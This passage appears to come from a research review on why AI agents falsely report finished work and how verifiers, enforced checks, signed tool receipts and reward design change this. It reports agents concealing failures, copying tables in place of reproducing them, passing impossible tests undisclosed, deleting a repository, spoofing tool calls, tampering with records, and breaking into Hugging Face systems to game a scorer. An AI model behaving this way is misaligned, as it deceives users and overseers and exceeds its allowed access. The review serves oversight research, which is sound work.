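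Simple changes to the prompt reduce concealment, which suggests that most concealment in neutral settings is of the first two kinds. But giving the agent a place to report a failure does not always prevent deception. The report in *DECEPEVAL*'s aircraft task, like those in other tool-use tasks, already had a field for what the tool returned and allowed the status "pending". Deception still averaged 51.3% once the prompts supplied a motive.

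### What a reader can learn from text alone

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) use two theorems to argue that an overseer who sees only a model's text cannot reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications. If they are right, careful reading alone would not reliably expose a well-written false report.

The first concerns a model that responds to a question and has no other information about the world. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model states its conclusion. If it doesn't, an honest model declines to answer. The model sees the same question in both cases, so it must give each response with the same probability in both. Let honesty mean giving the right response with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The two responses are different, so their probabilities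 would add up to at least

2(1 − ε)

For any ε below 0.5, this is more than 1, which is impossible.

This theorem does not apply to an agent with a checker, because the agent's test results can differ depending on whether the login page works. Mason and Anand remark that the theorem still holds for a system that uses tools, provided the reader sees only text. The proof does not support this, because limiting the reader to text does not limit how the agent can respond to its test results.

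The second theorem covers models that do have outside information. An overseer rewards the model's answers but can only run checks that stay under a budget *B*. Suppose a particular claim takes more than *B* to check, whether it is true or fabricated. The overseer then sees the same thing in both cases and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no training based on these rewards can teach the model to make the claim when it is true and abstain when it is not.

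The theorem assumes that the check takes too many resources to run, which usually isn't true of a test suite that finishes in a minute. The proof also assumes that equal rewards change the model in the same way. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the change also depends on the model's input, which here includes documents or test results that differ between the two cases. A model rewarded for honesty where checks are easy to run might also report honestly in other cases. The theorem therefore shows that an incentive is missing, but it does not show that honesty is impossible to learn. Mason and Anand checked their formal results with software, but they acknowledge that this does not establish whether their definitions describe real systems.

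Even if these objections hold, a report, like a passing test, is evidence of success only if its wording is more likely after a success than after a failure. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its tasks and writes "all tests pass" after every success and after 80% of its failures. Of 100 reports, 92 contain the phrase and 60 of those are true, so reading it raises the chance of success only from 60% to 65%. If the agent also writes it after every failure, the chance stays at 60%. Mason and Anand also prove that further judges cannot recover information missing from a report if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on.

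Mason and Anand's own data suggest that honest and false reports often read differently. They asked four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. Fabricated answers tended to be longer, and length alone separated them from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.63. In tests on the same four model families, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, because the models expressed more confidence when they fabricated. A reader who knew this could reverse the ranking and get 0.64 to 0.72.

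They also tried a signal from outside the text, the entropy of the model's word probabilities, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Its AUROC was 0.757. If an overseer could check 30% of the answers, checking the longest ones raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%, and checking those with the highest entropy raised it to 90.2%. Entropy failed on citations because it was lower when the models invented references than when they recalled real ones. These results come from small models answering questions, so they do not show how well either signal would detect an agent's false report about its own work.

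### Showing the reader the checker's output

Mason and Anand's definition of text-only observation excludes records of where a claim came from, so their impossibility result doesn't apply to a reader who receives the checker's raw output. But a test log that the agent copies into its message is still text the agent wrote, and a model can generate "300 passed" without running anything. The harness therefore has to record the output and deliver it separately from the agent's message.

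Mason and Anand call this kind of link between a claim and its source "provenance binding". They consider it necessary but not sufficient, and they tested it only by checking whether cited publications existed.

Even an authentic record helps only when working and broken code produce different results. The invented test suite from earlier passes 95% of correct work and 30% of wrong work. A reader who sees its result can put the chance of success at 83% after a pass and 10% after a fail, whatever the agent reports. But when wrong code passes, the record looks the same as it would for correct code, so the reader knows no more about those faults than the agent does.

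The record also has to match the claim. If the agent chooses which run to show, it can present a passing run from before its last edit, or one that covered only a small part of the test suite. If it can edit the tests, it can change what the code must do to pass. The reader therefore needs to know which version of the code ran against which tests, and whether earlier attempts failed.

Reading the record takes time too, so the overseer's budget still matters. The transcripts in Guo and colleagues' study already contained the error messages from the broken tools, but the users in their model never saw them. In the formula at the start of this section, *v* stays at zero if nobody opens the log. A one-line test result from the harness is much quicker to read than a transcript with hundreds of entries, but the user sees it only if whoever runs the agent chooses to show it.

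## Requiring the check or giving it to someone else

Whoever sets up an agent can make a check optional, require it or give it to someone else. Requiring the check made a large difference in the computer-aided design experiment, where agents had to see measurements of their final code before claiming success. That check measured exactly the requirements in the specification, which is rarely possible in longer or less clearly defined work.

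### Reminders, gates and reviewers

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to seven coding models. Without these additions, the models followed only 6.2–13.6% of their file-editing turns with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run.

The table groups the designs by who does the checking and when, and shows the range of average changes in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

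| Design | TerminalBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, given at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Gate that sends the agent back when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

A gate can reject the agent's attempt to finish and make it do more work, but the agent still chooses what to check. A separate reviewer starts without the agent's earlier conversation and can run its own checks in the agent's workspace. It cannot change the work, and it returns its findings to the agent for repair. On TerminalBench, review cost 1.13 to 1.25 times as much as the ordinary set-up, compared with 1.60 to 1.76 times for gates that rejected the agent's attempt to finish.

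Extra checking sometimes made results worse. Six of the eight gate designs lowered Kimi K2.7 Code's score on TerminalBench. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max was told to verify its work and deleted a repository so that it could test again. The deletion removed something the task required, and the run failed, although the same model had passed without the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues scored the agents on solved tasks, not on their messages, so the scores can't show whether the agents became more candid about their remaining failures.

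Enforcing a check also does little if the agent wrote the check badly. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a "verifier–deployment gap", in which an agent keeps scoring well on its own tests while its score on a hidden evaluation is low or falling. To measure the gap, the researchers keep the hidden results out of every file and prompt the agent can see.

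### Sixteen agents and one faulty database entry

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026) tested enforcement on open-ended research. Sixteen separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 searched a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals) for the best one for storing methane. Each agent had up to a week, 1,610 hours of processor time and a spending limit of $280.

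Kim randomly assigned eight of sixteen agents to a group with seven enforced checks. Among other things, the checks covered implausibly high capacities, the validity of structures and simulation settings, and required the agent to reproduce its main result from saved files. The other eight agents received the same scientific norms as advice.

| Number of agents that | Enforced checks (8 agents) | Advice only (8 agents) |
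|---|---|---|
| Re-ran their final calculation before reporting it | 8 | 1 |
| Corrected an earlier result of their own | 6 | 4 |
| Gave job numbers for tracing their calculations | 4 | 4 |
| Said that their search was unfinished | 3 | 3 |
| Named a sound database entry as the best material | 1 | 0 |
| Tried to disprove their own claim | 2 | 3 |
| Modified structures to look for better ones | 3 | 5 |
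| Estimated the computing cost of their plans | 1 | 4 |

The difference in the first row is statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), but the enforced rules required this re-run. Across five kinds of checking, the totals were 19 for the group with enforcement and 9 for the other group, or 11 and 8 excluding the re-run. Enforcement therefore led to the required re-run but, as far as this small experiment can show, little other checking.

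The groups' reports did not differ on the two measures closest to candour. Each group had the same number of agents who made their calculations traceable, and the same number who admitted that their search was unfinished. With eight agents in a group, only a very large difference could have been detected.

Kim found no improvement in the validity of the conclusions, but the experiment had almost no power to detect one, because 15 of the 16 agents named the same faulty entry. That database entry was missing the charged groups that sit between the real material's layers, so the simulation filled the gaps with methane and gave a capacity of about 207 cm³ per cm³, about 7 higher than the best valid entry. The one agent that named a different material had never examined the faulty entry.

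Re-running the calculation could not expose this error, because the number was correct for the file. One agent reproduced the number with a fresh random seed and passed every enforced audit. It could truthfully have written "I reproduced this value", but its claim to have found the best material was false. In the first section's terms, enforcement raised the check's *c* to 1, but its *d* for this error was zero.

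At least ten agents recorded evidence of a problem, such as the material's very low density, but took it as the reason for the high capacity. One agent in the enforced group calculated that the structure had an unbalanced charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

The required checks may also have displaced exploration. Kim counted four kinds of exploratory behaviour, which totalled 10 in the group with enforced checks and 17 in the group given only advice, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The agents given only advice built 2,207 modified structures, compared with 46 for those with enforced checks, but one agent built 1,713 of the 2,207. A trade-off between checking and exploring is plausible, since 12 of the 16 agents stopped because they had reached their spending limit.

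### Removing the judges from a working system

Removing an enforced check is a more direct way to measure its effect. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, built Artisan, an agent that reproduces numerical tables from software-engineering papers. Artisan receives the paper, its code and data, and a copy of the table with the digits hidden, and must write a script that recalculates the numbers.

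Two judges examine each script the agent submits. The output judge runs it in a fresh environment and compares the numbers with the published ones. The method judge, a language model, reads the script to decide whether it recalculates the results or copies them. If either judge rejects the script, the agent gets the reason and can try again. Baek and Pradel ran Artisan with GPT-5.1 on 60 tables, then repeated the test with one part removed each time.

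| Version | Reproduced | Copied results | Wrong numbers | Script failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 44 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Without the method judge | 27 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Without the output judge | 27 | 1 | 19 | 13 |
| Without the formatting tool | 35 | 9 | 13 | 3 |

A copied table matches the published one perfectly, so comparing numbers cannot detect it. Without the method judge, copied results rose from 2 to 21. The judge's rejections also led the agent to produce more genuine reproductions, 44 compared with 27 without the judge. Blocking copies alone would not have raised that number.

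Without the output judge, 32 scripts produced wrong numbers or failed to run, compared with 14 in the full system. The agent could have run its own script before submitting it, but as Baek and Pradel point out, the improvement came from enforcing this check at submission.

The formatting tool arranges the output of a calculation into the layout of the published table, a tedious task on which the agent often got stuck without the tool. It doesn't check the agent's work, but removing it raised the number of copied results from 2 to 9. The agent seems to have copied some results to avoid the formatting, and the tool reduced copying by making that task easier.

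The method judge put 81% of 90 test scripts into the right one of three classes. It mostly erred by confusing full reproductions with partial ones, both of which Artisan accepts. It correctly accepted or rejected 85 of the 90 scripts, wrongly accepting 3 of 30 copies and rejecting 2 of 60 genuine reproductions. The experiment scored only the scripts, so it does not show whether the agent ever told a user that a copied table was a reproduction.

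### A verifier between the agent and its report

In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) removed a verification stage from an agent that tests practice applications for security flaws and reports what it finds. In this stage, a second model compares each proposed finding with the recorded evidence, and ordinary code applies that model's verdict before the report goes out. Moutesidis fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, then ran the agent ten times with the stage and ten times without it.

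| Median per run | With the stage | Without the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Findings withheld as false | 2 | 0 |
| Findings reported | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Precision (share of reported findings judged true) | 0.471 | 0.353 |

Removing the stage lowered precision by about 12 percentage points (*p* = 0.0087). Even with the stage, more than half of the findings in a typical report were judged false. A model from the same family as the agent made those judgements without being told which group a finding came from. A planned human review has not yet taken place.

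Moutesidis concludes that the verification stage clearly affected what the system reported, not what the agent could find. Twice, an agent working without the stage recognised that a finding was false but could not remove it, because only that stage could remove findings. A user would have seen those false findings.

A further 40 runs tested the effects of the second model and the coded rules separately. On the application where precision could vary, median precision was 0.400 with neither, 0.312 with the rules alone, 0.444 with the model alone and 0.500 with both. With only five runs in each group, the exact order of the medians is uncertain. The model withheld 29 findings, while the rules for accepting findings withheld none.

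### A truer agent or a filtered report

The user may see the same improvement whether a filter blocks false claims or the agent makes fewer of them. But the filter's benefit disappears when someone switches it off or the agent makes a kind of claim that the filter does not cover. The agent may also keep relying on a false claim in later work after the filter has blocked it.

The effect of a pure filter is a matter of arithmetic. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false before filtering, *t* the share of false claims the filter stops, and *g* the share of true claims it stops by mistake. Then the share of delivered claims that are false is

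*f*(1 − *t*) / [*f*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*)]

In the 40-run study, the full verification stage stopped about 23% of the false findings and 6% of the true ones. If 40% of the proposed findings are true, a filter with those rates would raise precision from 40% to 45%. The measured medians were 40% and 50%, but there were too few runs to conclude from the extra five points that the agent had begun to propose better findings.

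To tell whether agents have become more truthful or the filter is only blocking their false claims, a researcher has to record the claims before the filter acts, or remove the filter later and see whether the old rate of false claims returns. The retail customer service verifier described earlier was a filter. Its agents falsely claimed to have completed tasks about as often as agents in a minimal set-up, but fewer of those claims reached users.

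Artisan falls between filtering the agent's work and changing the agent. Its judges send faulty work back, and the agent then produces better work on the same table. Nobody tested whether the agent would afterward be less inclined to copy the next table without the judges. An external check can also influence the agent during the conversation, as the telecom customers in tau2-bench may have done when they could see that their phones still didn't work.

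Some external checkers don't communicate with the agent. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose among five finished attempts at each task. One part of the checker writes the acceptance criteria from the task alone, so the agent's account can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". Other parts run the checks and review the evidence. If they cannot establish that a requirement was met, the checker withholds full approval.

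On the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed, this method ranked a passing attempt first on 30, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model to score the transcripts. However, Sun and colleagues counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, which may favour a method that sorts attempts into a few verdicts over one that gives finely graded scores. Better selection also doesn't make any of the five original reports more truthful.

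A checker can narrow a claim instead of blocking it. One agent described earlier had tested a plugin with a stand-in program and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests a faithful version: "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms." It recommends checking each claim before delivery, as an aid to review, and listing any checks that are still pending.

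### Tool receipts

To check claims automatically, the software needs a reliable account of what the agent did. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes signed records of tool calls. The steps are as follows:

1. The agent asks for a tool call, such as a search for emails from Alice.
2. The surrounding software runs the call and writes a receipt. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few key facts, and codes computed from the exact input and output.
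3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key. The model never receives the key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that did not happen.
4. The model writes its answer, labels each claim as a direct result, an inference or another type, and cites the receipt behind it.
5. The software compares the claims with the receipts and marks each one for the user.

If the answer mentions five emails and the receipt records three, the software can detect the difference without judging how confident the answer sounds. In the login example, a missing receipt would expose an agent that falsely claimed to have run the tests, and a receipt for 12 tests would contradict a claim that 300 had passed. But a receipt, like any record of a check, can't show a fault that the tests missed.

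Basu tested the method on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages. He inserted an error into 1,200 of them and left 600 clean. The table compares the share of errors the method detected with the share detected by a classifier trained on features of the response.

| Inserted error | Receipts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
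| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| An inference presented as a tool's result | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios and less than 15 milliseconds of added time. The overall rate does not match the table, because each type of error appeared equally often and the six rates average 87%. None of the six rates corresponds to a whole number out of 200 cases, so they may be averages over repeated runs.

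The scenarios also suit the method, because the inserted errors are the kinds the receipts were designed to reveal. Real agents may make subtler errors, such as paraphrasing a correct result misleadingly. The labels also depend on the model's cooperation. Models supplied them in 85–92% of responses, and a model could label all its inferences as direct results. Basu measured how many errors the software caught but not whether agents made fewer, so the results only support using the software as a filter.

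*Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a later design that ties each piece of evidence to the exact words it supports and to the run that produced them. An auditor can then replay the record to confirm that the claim and the evidence belong together. The auditor still has to trust the program that runs the tools and the one that logs their output.

An agent can misreport even when it has receipts. In a test from Gao's (2026) *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, all 122 verdicts that models gave after receiving receipts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded the models' authority. A user who relied on the explanation accompanying a correct verdict might therefore have been misinformed.

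### Impossible tasks and a record the agent cannot edit

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) studied what agents disclose when they pass a test without doing the work. No solution to the coding tasks could both follow the specification and pass the visible tests, so an honest agent that passed had to report that its pass was illegitimate. The host computer kept a signed log of every tool call and ran its own tests, both outside the agent's control.

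Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Nine more passes came from runs in which the prompt announced a reviewer, so Ghosh had 55 cases to check for disclosure.

| Model | Disclosed without being asked | Disclosed when asked for a final report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 47 | 47 of 47 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

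In most cases where Sonnet and Opus disclosed nothing, they had written no text at all rather than a false statement. The run ended as soon as the tests passed, and nothing required a message. A user who saw only the passing result would still have been misled. The request for a report asked for "anything they should know", which invites disclosure, so a report written without that prompt might disclose less.

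Disclosure rose from almost none to complete when agents were asked for a report. The host kept the secure record in every run, so these figures are not evidence that the record made agents candid.

Ghosh varied what agents were told about being watched, but this part of the study measured what the agents did rather than what they reported. Each version added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions on the same 60 impossible tasks.

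| Added sentence | Illegitimate passes |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| A plain rule against the practice | 1 |

Sonnet's success on solvable versions of the tasks hardly changed. The plain rule worked best even though it mentioned no observer, so the notices may have worked by making the expected behaviour clear rather than by making the agent expect to be caught. In a later test, Ghosh offered the agent a channel that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded. Illegitimate passes did not increase, and none came through that channel.

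In a smaller trial of 40 runs, the agent had to leave a written report. In five of them, before running any tests, Sonnet wrote that they had passed. The tests then failed, and it corrected the report each time. No false claim of success remained at the end, and the earlier claims appeared only in the log of tool calls. These five cases are direct evidence of a check making a report more truthful, though the trial had no comparison group without tests.

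The secure record was less useful for detection than Ghosh had expected. A model that read only the final reports identified all 55 illegitimate passes, because the agents had admitted them. Fixed rules applied to the record found 27. Each method also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, usually for real but unrelated behaviour.

Judging an agent only by the record of its actions can also make an honest agent look dishonest. In a pilot with a small model, nine reports of completion were labeled false based on the record alone, although the agent had openly explained what it had done in all nine. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record together with the report. All the main results come from one company's models on small programming tasks, and the judge was from the same model family.

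### What the checks cost

Receipts add almost no time, but checks that run the work again can add a lot. Artisan averaged 48 minutes and $0.45 per table with the output judge, and 12 minutes and $0.28 without it. Without the judge, it was faster and cheaper partly because the agent often stopped early with a script that didn't work. Software can limit the added time and expense by checking only doubtful claims. Bronder's automatic rule, for example, fetched a missing value only for answers that lacked support.

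False alarms become a larger problem as agents improve. Suppose a checker catches 91% of false reports and wrongly flags 4% of true ones, the rates Basu published. In his benchmark, two thirds of the scenarios contained an error, so about 98% of the alarms would be right. If one report in ten is false, 72% of the alarms are right. If one in fifty is false, only 32% are right, so a user who investigates each alarm will usually find nothing wrong.

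*Veritas* (2026) tested software that writes a checker for each task. On TerminalBench, these checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong ones. Giving the checker-writing agent more information sometimes made its checkers worse, because the agent added requirements that correct solutions did not meet. In one set-up, a third of the candidates received no verdict, so the surrounding software needs a rule for whether to let an unchecked report through.

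A false alarm does more damage if it leads to a rewrite. *Vestrum* (2026) describes an auditor that re-examined every finished answer to a set of memory questions and rewrote 82 of 120, repairing 5 and breaking 9. A narrower auditor, limited to questions about counts and states, repaired 6 and broke 4. Checking the sources as the agent wrote each note worked much better, repairing 17 of the 18 notes examined during development.

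Withholding claims can also remove true ones. The full verification stage in the security study kept 76 of the 81 findings judged true, or 93.8%. Moutesidis had required 95% confidence that the stage kept at least 90%, and the data did not meet that requirement. One true finding was lost because the system had masked private details in the evidence, including the passage the verifier needed to quote.

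Agents can also work to meet a requirement without making their reports much more useful. *Knowing When to Stop* gave agents a tool for handing a blocked task to a person, with a form that asked about the obstacle, the evidence and the help needed. The share of runs that used their whole budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The forms almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7% gave only a partial account of the agent's progress and what it had verified. The person taking over would have to work out the rest from the files and the transcript.

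## What training teaches a model to do with a checker

The same checker can change one model's reports but not another's. In Wang's experiment, access to reliable evidence greatly reduced incorrect claims by DeepSeek V4 Pro but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol misled its user in nearly all of its incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. How a model reports its work evidently varies with the task, and what its training rewarded may explain much of the variation.

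In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a test suite, a reference answer, another model or a person. If the grader scores work that only looks finished as highly as finished work, it also rewards the model for falsely reporting that the work is finished.

### Rewards for looking finished

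Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 when it accepts a report of success and 0 otherwise, and it rejects 70% of false claims. An agent that has failed gets 0 for admitting it and an average of 0.3 for claiming success, so training favours false claims even though the grader rejects most of them. If the grader gave 0.4 for admitting failure, training would favour honesty.

Ryan Greenblatt hypothesizes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that something like this happens in practice. He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects the behaviour is a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than a coherent plan to deceive, and he mainly blames how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

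Several of his examples involve checkers. In one, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its tasks could run concurrently and be interrupted. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran unchanged code. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

Greenblatt also found that agents tended to avoid testing whether a whole program worked, and instead ran narrow tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that failing tests were associated with low rewards in training, so the models learned to avoid tests that might fail while still appearing thorough. He is less confident in this explanation than in his others, and notes that the models may simply have poor judgement about testing. If his guess is right, training can make agents less likely to run useful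 checks, and make the checks they do run less likely to detect faults.

Enforcing a check did not always make it reliable. One system let an agent stop only after it wrote a set sentence saying it had completed a checklist, and the agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to less critical reviews.

One researcher made these observations, mostly of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. He says the unusual difficulty of his tasks probably made the behaviour more common. He also estimated about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks equally demanding relative to the models' abilities.

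OpenAI's o3, an earlier model released in 2025, offers more direct evidence about the cause. OpenAI trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chains of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. The model sometimes claimed to have taken actions that it had not taken. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. To fix this, OpenAI trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

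That later result does not show that the remedy failed, because nobody has published the rate for a GPT-5.6 model trained without it, and that rate might have been higher. The OverclaimBench reviews were also long but feasible, and a model that has learned to report that a task is impossible may not have learned to report that it stopped before finishing.

OpenAI still uses the deception tests it first discussed in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", after finding this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Judging by the test's name, a model can call a tool to get around a requirement, so a tool call in the transcript is not always a sign of careful work.

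A grader that reads the transcript as well as the final message is more likely to catch false claims. But if it scores only the run as a whole, a successful run in which the agent skipped a check also reinforces the skipping. Smyth and colleagues therefore distinguish what a grader can see from how it assigns credit. A grader that reads every tool call could score each step or return a single score at the end.

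Agents may also try to falsify the transcript. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to game the evaluation's scorer. Some expected the scorer to inspect their records and tested ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A training grader, like a user, therefore needs records that the agent cannot write.

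### When training never separates work from words

A rival explanation does not require the grader to make any mistakes. Suppose every task in training was easy enough for the model to do everything it reported. A model that had learned to finish its work and one that had learned to say it was finished would have behaved identically and earned the same rewards. The difference would appear only later, on a task where finishing the work took much more effort than claiming to have finished it.

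Smyth and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralization" and use "specification gaming" for exploiting a weak grader. They did not test either explanation. METR found that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, which fits both explanations because hard tasks tend to be difficult to grade and take a lot of effort to finish.

The two explanations predict different results from giving the grader better evidence on the same tasks. If the grader is at fault, false reports should fall. If the tasks are at fault, better evidence would help only once training included tasks on which agents report work they have not done. OpenAI's impossible tasks give agents the chance to make such reports, and their designers also know that any claim of success is false. An improvement after training on them would therefore not show which explanation was right.

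Some false claims may arise more simply, from models imitating human writing. People often write "I ran the tests" after running them, and a model trained on their messages can produce the same sentence where it fits the conversation, even if it hasn't run any tests. This can happen whether or not a grader has rewarded the claim.

### When bluffing pays better than finding the bug

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the effect of the reward directly by deliberately rewarding small models for unchecked claims during training.

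In the coding task, the model reads a Python function and its specification and answers CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. In one example, a function should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression but uses *n* − 2 where it should use *n* − 1. For a first term of 1, a step of 2 and *n* = 5, the right answer is 9 and the buggy function returns 7. Running the correct and buggy versions on this input confirms the bug.

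No test can confirm CORRECT in the same way, because a program that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. Training that rewards CORRECT when a program passes its tests therefore also rewards the model for bluffing on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. To study this case, the researchers rewarded CORRECT without running any tests, so that every buggy program stood for one whose bug the tests had missed.

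Let *b* be the reward for CORRECT and *r* the reward for a valid counterexample. An invalid counterexample gets no reward. If the model's counterexamples are valid with probability *p*, trying to find the bug has an average reward of *pr*, while the bluff always gets *b*.

The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If *k* of *n* answers to a buggy program are bluffs, their expected advantages over the average are

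bluff: ((*n* − *k*) / *n*) · (*b* − *pr*)

attempt: (*k* / *n*) · (*pr* − *b*)

Every group that contains both kinds of answer therefore favours the bluff when *b* > *pr*. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives if

*pr* / *b* > 1

One of their coding models produced valid counterexamples 73.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. To remove that model's incentive to bluff, the reward for a valid counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering CORRECT. Equal rewards would favour bluffing with CORRECT unless the model's counterexamples were always valid.

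Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on a logic task. The model receives facts, rules and a goal, and must label the goal "derivable" if it follows from the facts and rules or "underivable" if it doesn't. It can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. The checker could verify both, but the researchers gave a reward of *b* for "derivable" without a proof so that this answer would stand in for CORRECT. They measured honesty as the share of underivable goals that the model labeled "underivable". They classed a run as having survived if this share ended at 60% or more, and as having collapsed if it ended at 20% or less.

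Across seven combinations of task and model, no run with a starting ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Most runs that started below 1 collapsed, but some recovered, and a control with random rewards, called a lottery, helped explain why. The lottery gave the honest answer a reward of *r* with probability *p*, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. The average reward was the same at the start as under the checker, but getting better at producing valid evidence did not increase the model's reward.

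| Logic task | Starting ratio *pr*/*b* | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step proofs | 0.95 | All four runs recovered, to 68–85% honest | All collapsed |
| Two-step proofs | 0.93 | One of two runs survived | The one run collapsed |
| Three-step proofs | 0.92 | Three runs ended at 20–47% honest | Three runs ended at 0–0.2% |

In the recovering runs at 0.95, the share of valid attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, which lifted the current ratio above 1. For honesty to survive, the model must become good enough at proving the honest answer before bluffs crowd out its attempts to do so. The researchers fitted a model of this process to other runs and recorded its prediction for the last row in advance. It gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none did.

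The simple condition leaves out the correct programs, on which CORRECT is the right answer. Training on those programs makes the model say CORRECT more often on buggy ones too. With this effect included, one training step makes the model more honest only if

*p̃r* / *b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* · *W*ₒ*c* / (*W*ₜ*b*)

- *p̃* is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers.
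- *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure how much the model still varies its answer on buggy and correct programs respectively.
- *c* is how much more the right answer earns than the wrong one on a correct program.
- *s* measures how strongly an update on correct programs shifts the answer on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs.

As the model settles on CORRECT for the correct programs, *W*ₒ falls and κ shrinks, so a run can become less honest at first and recover later. On code, 1 + κ began at about 2.1. In runs with a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. Someone who evaluated such a run early would conclude that the reward had failed.

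Rewarding bug detection too heavily can also make models call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, the two coding models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 training steps, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they detected most bugs but called about half of the correct programs buggy, recognising only 45% and 52%. In one run that used only buggy programs, a model went from recognising 80% of correct programs to recognising none after 30 steps.

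The researchers therefore suggest starting with a large reward for proven honest answers and reducing it once the model has improved. On the three-step logic task, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs at a reward level where the untrained model fell to 4–15%.

Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to test whether collapsed models could still tell derivable from underivable goals. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It ranked derivable above underivable goals with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the distinction was still present in the activations, which supports calling the behaviour a bluff. But at its original cutoff, the probe labelled 55–98% of the underivable goals derivable, as the models did. Separating the two kinds of goal in a collapsed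 model would therefore require a new cutoff, and finding the distinction in the activations does not establish what the model believes.

These models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and answered one question at a time. Each coding result comes from a single run. It is unknown whether the threshold holds for larger models on open-ended work. The checker was part of the reward, not a tool the model could call. A model that could run code while answering would probably find more valid counterexamples. That would raise *p* and the expected reward for honestly reporting a bug, but the experiments did not test this.

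### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also depend on how sure the agent says it is. After their pilot study of search and code tools, Xuan and colleagues trained agents this way, using a method they call Calibration Agentic RL. Three small Qwen models answered factual questions by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia and had to state their confidence in each answer. The ordinary method, Search-R1, rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

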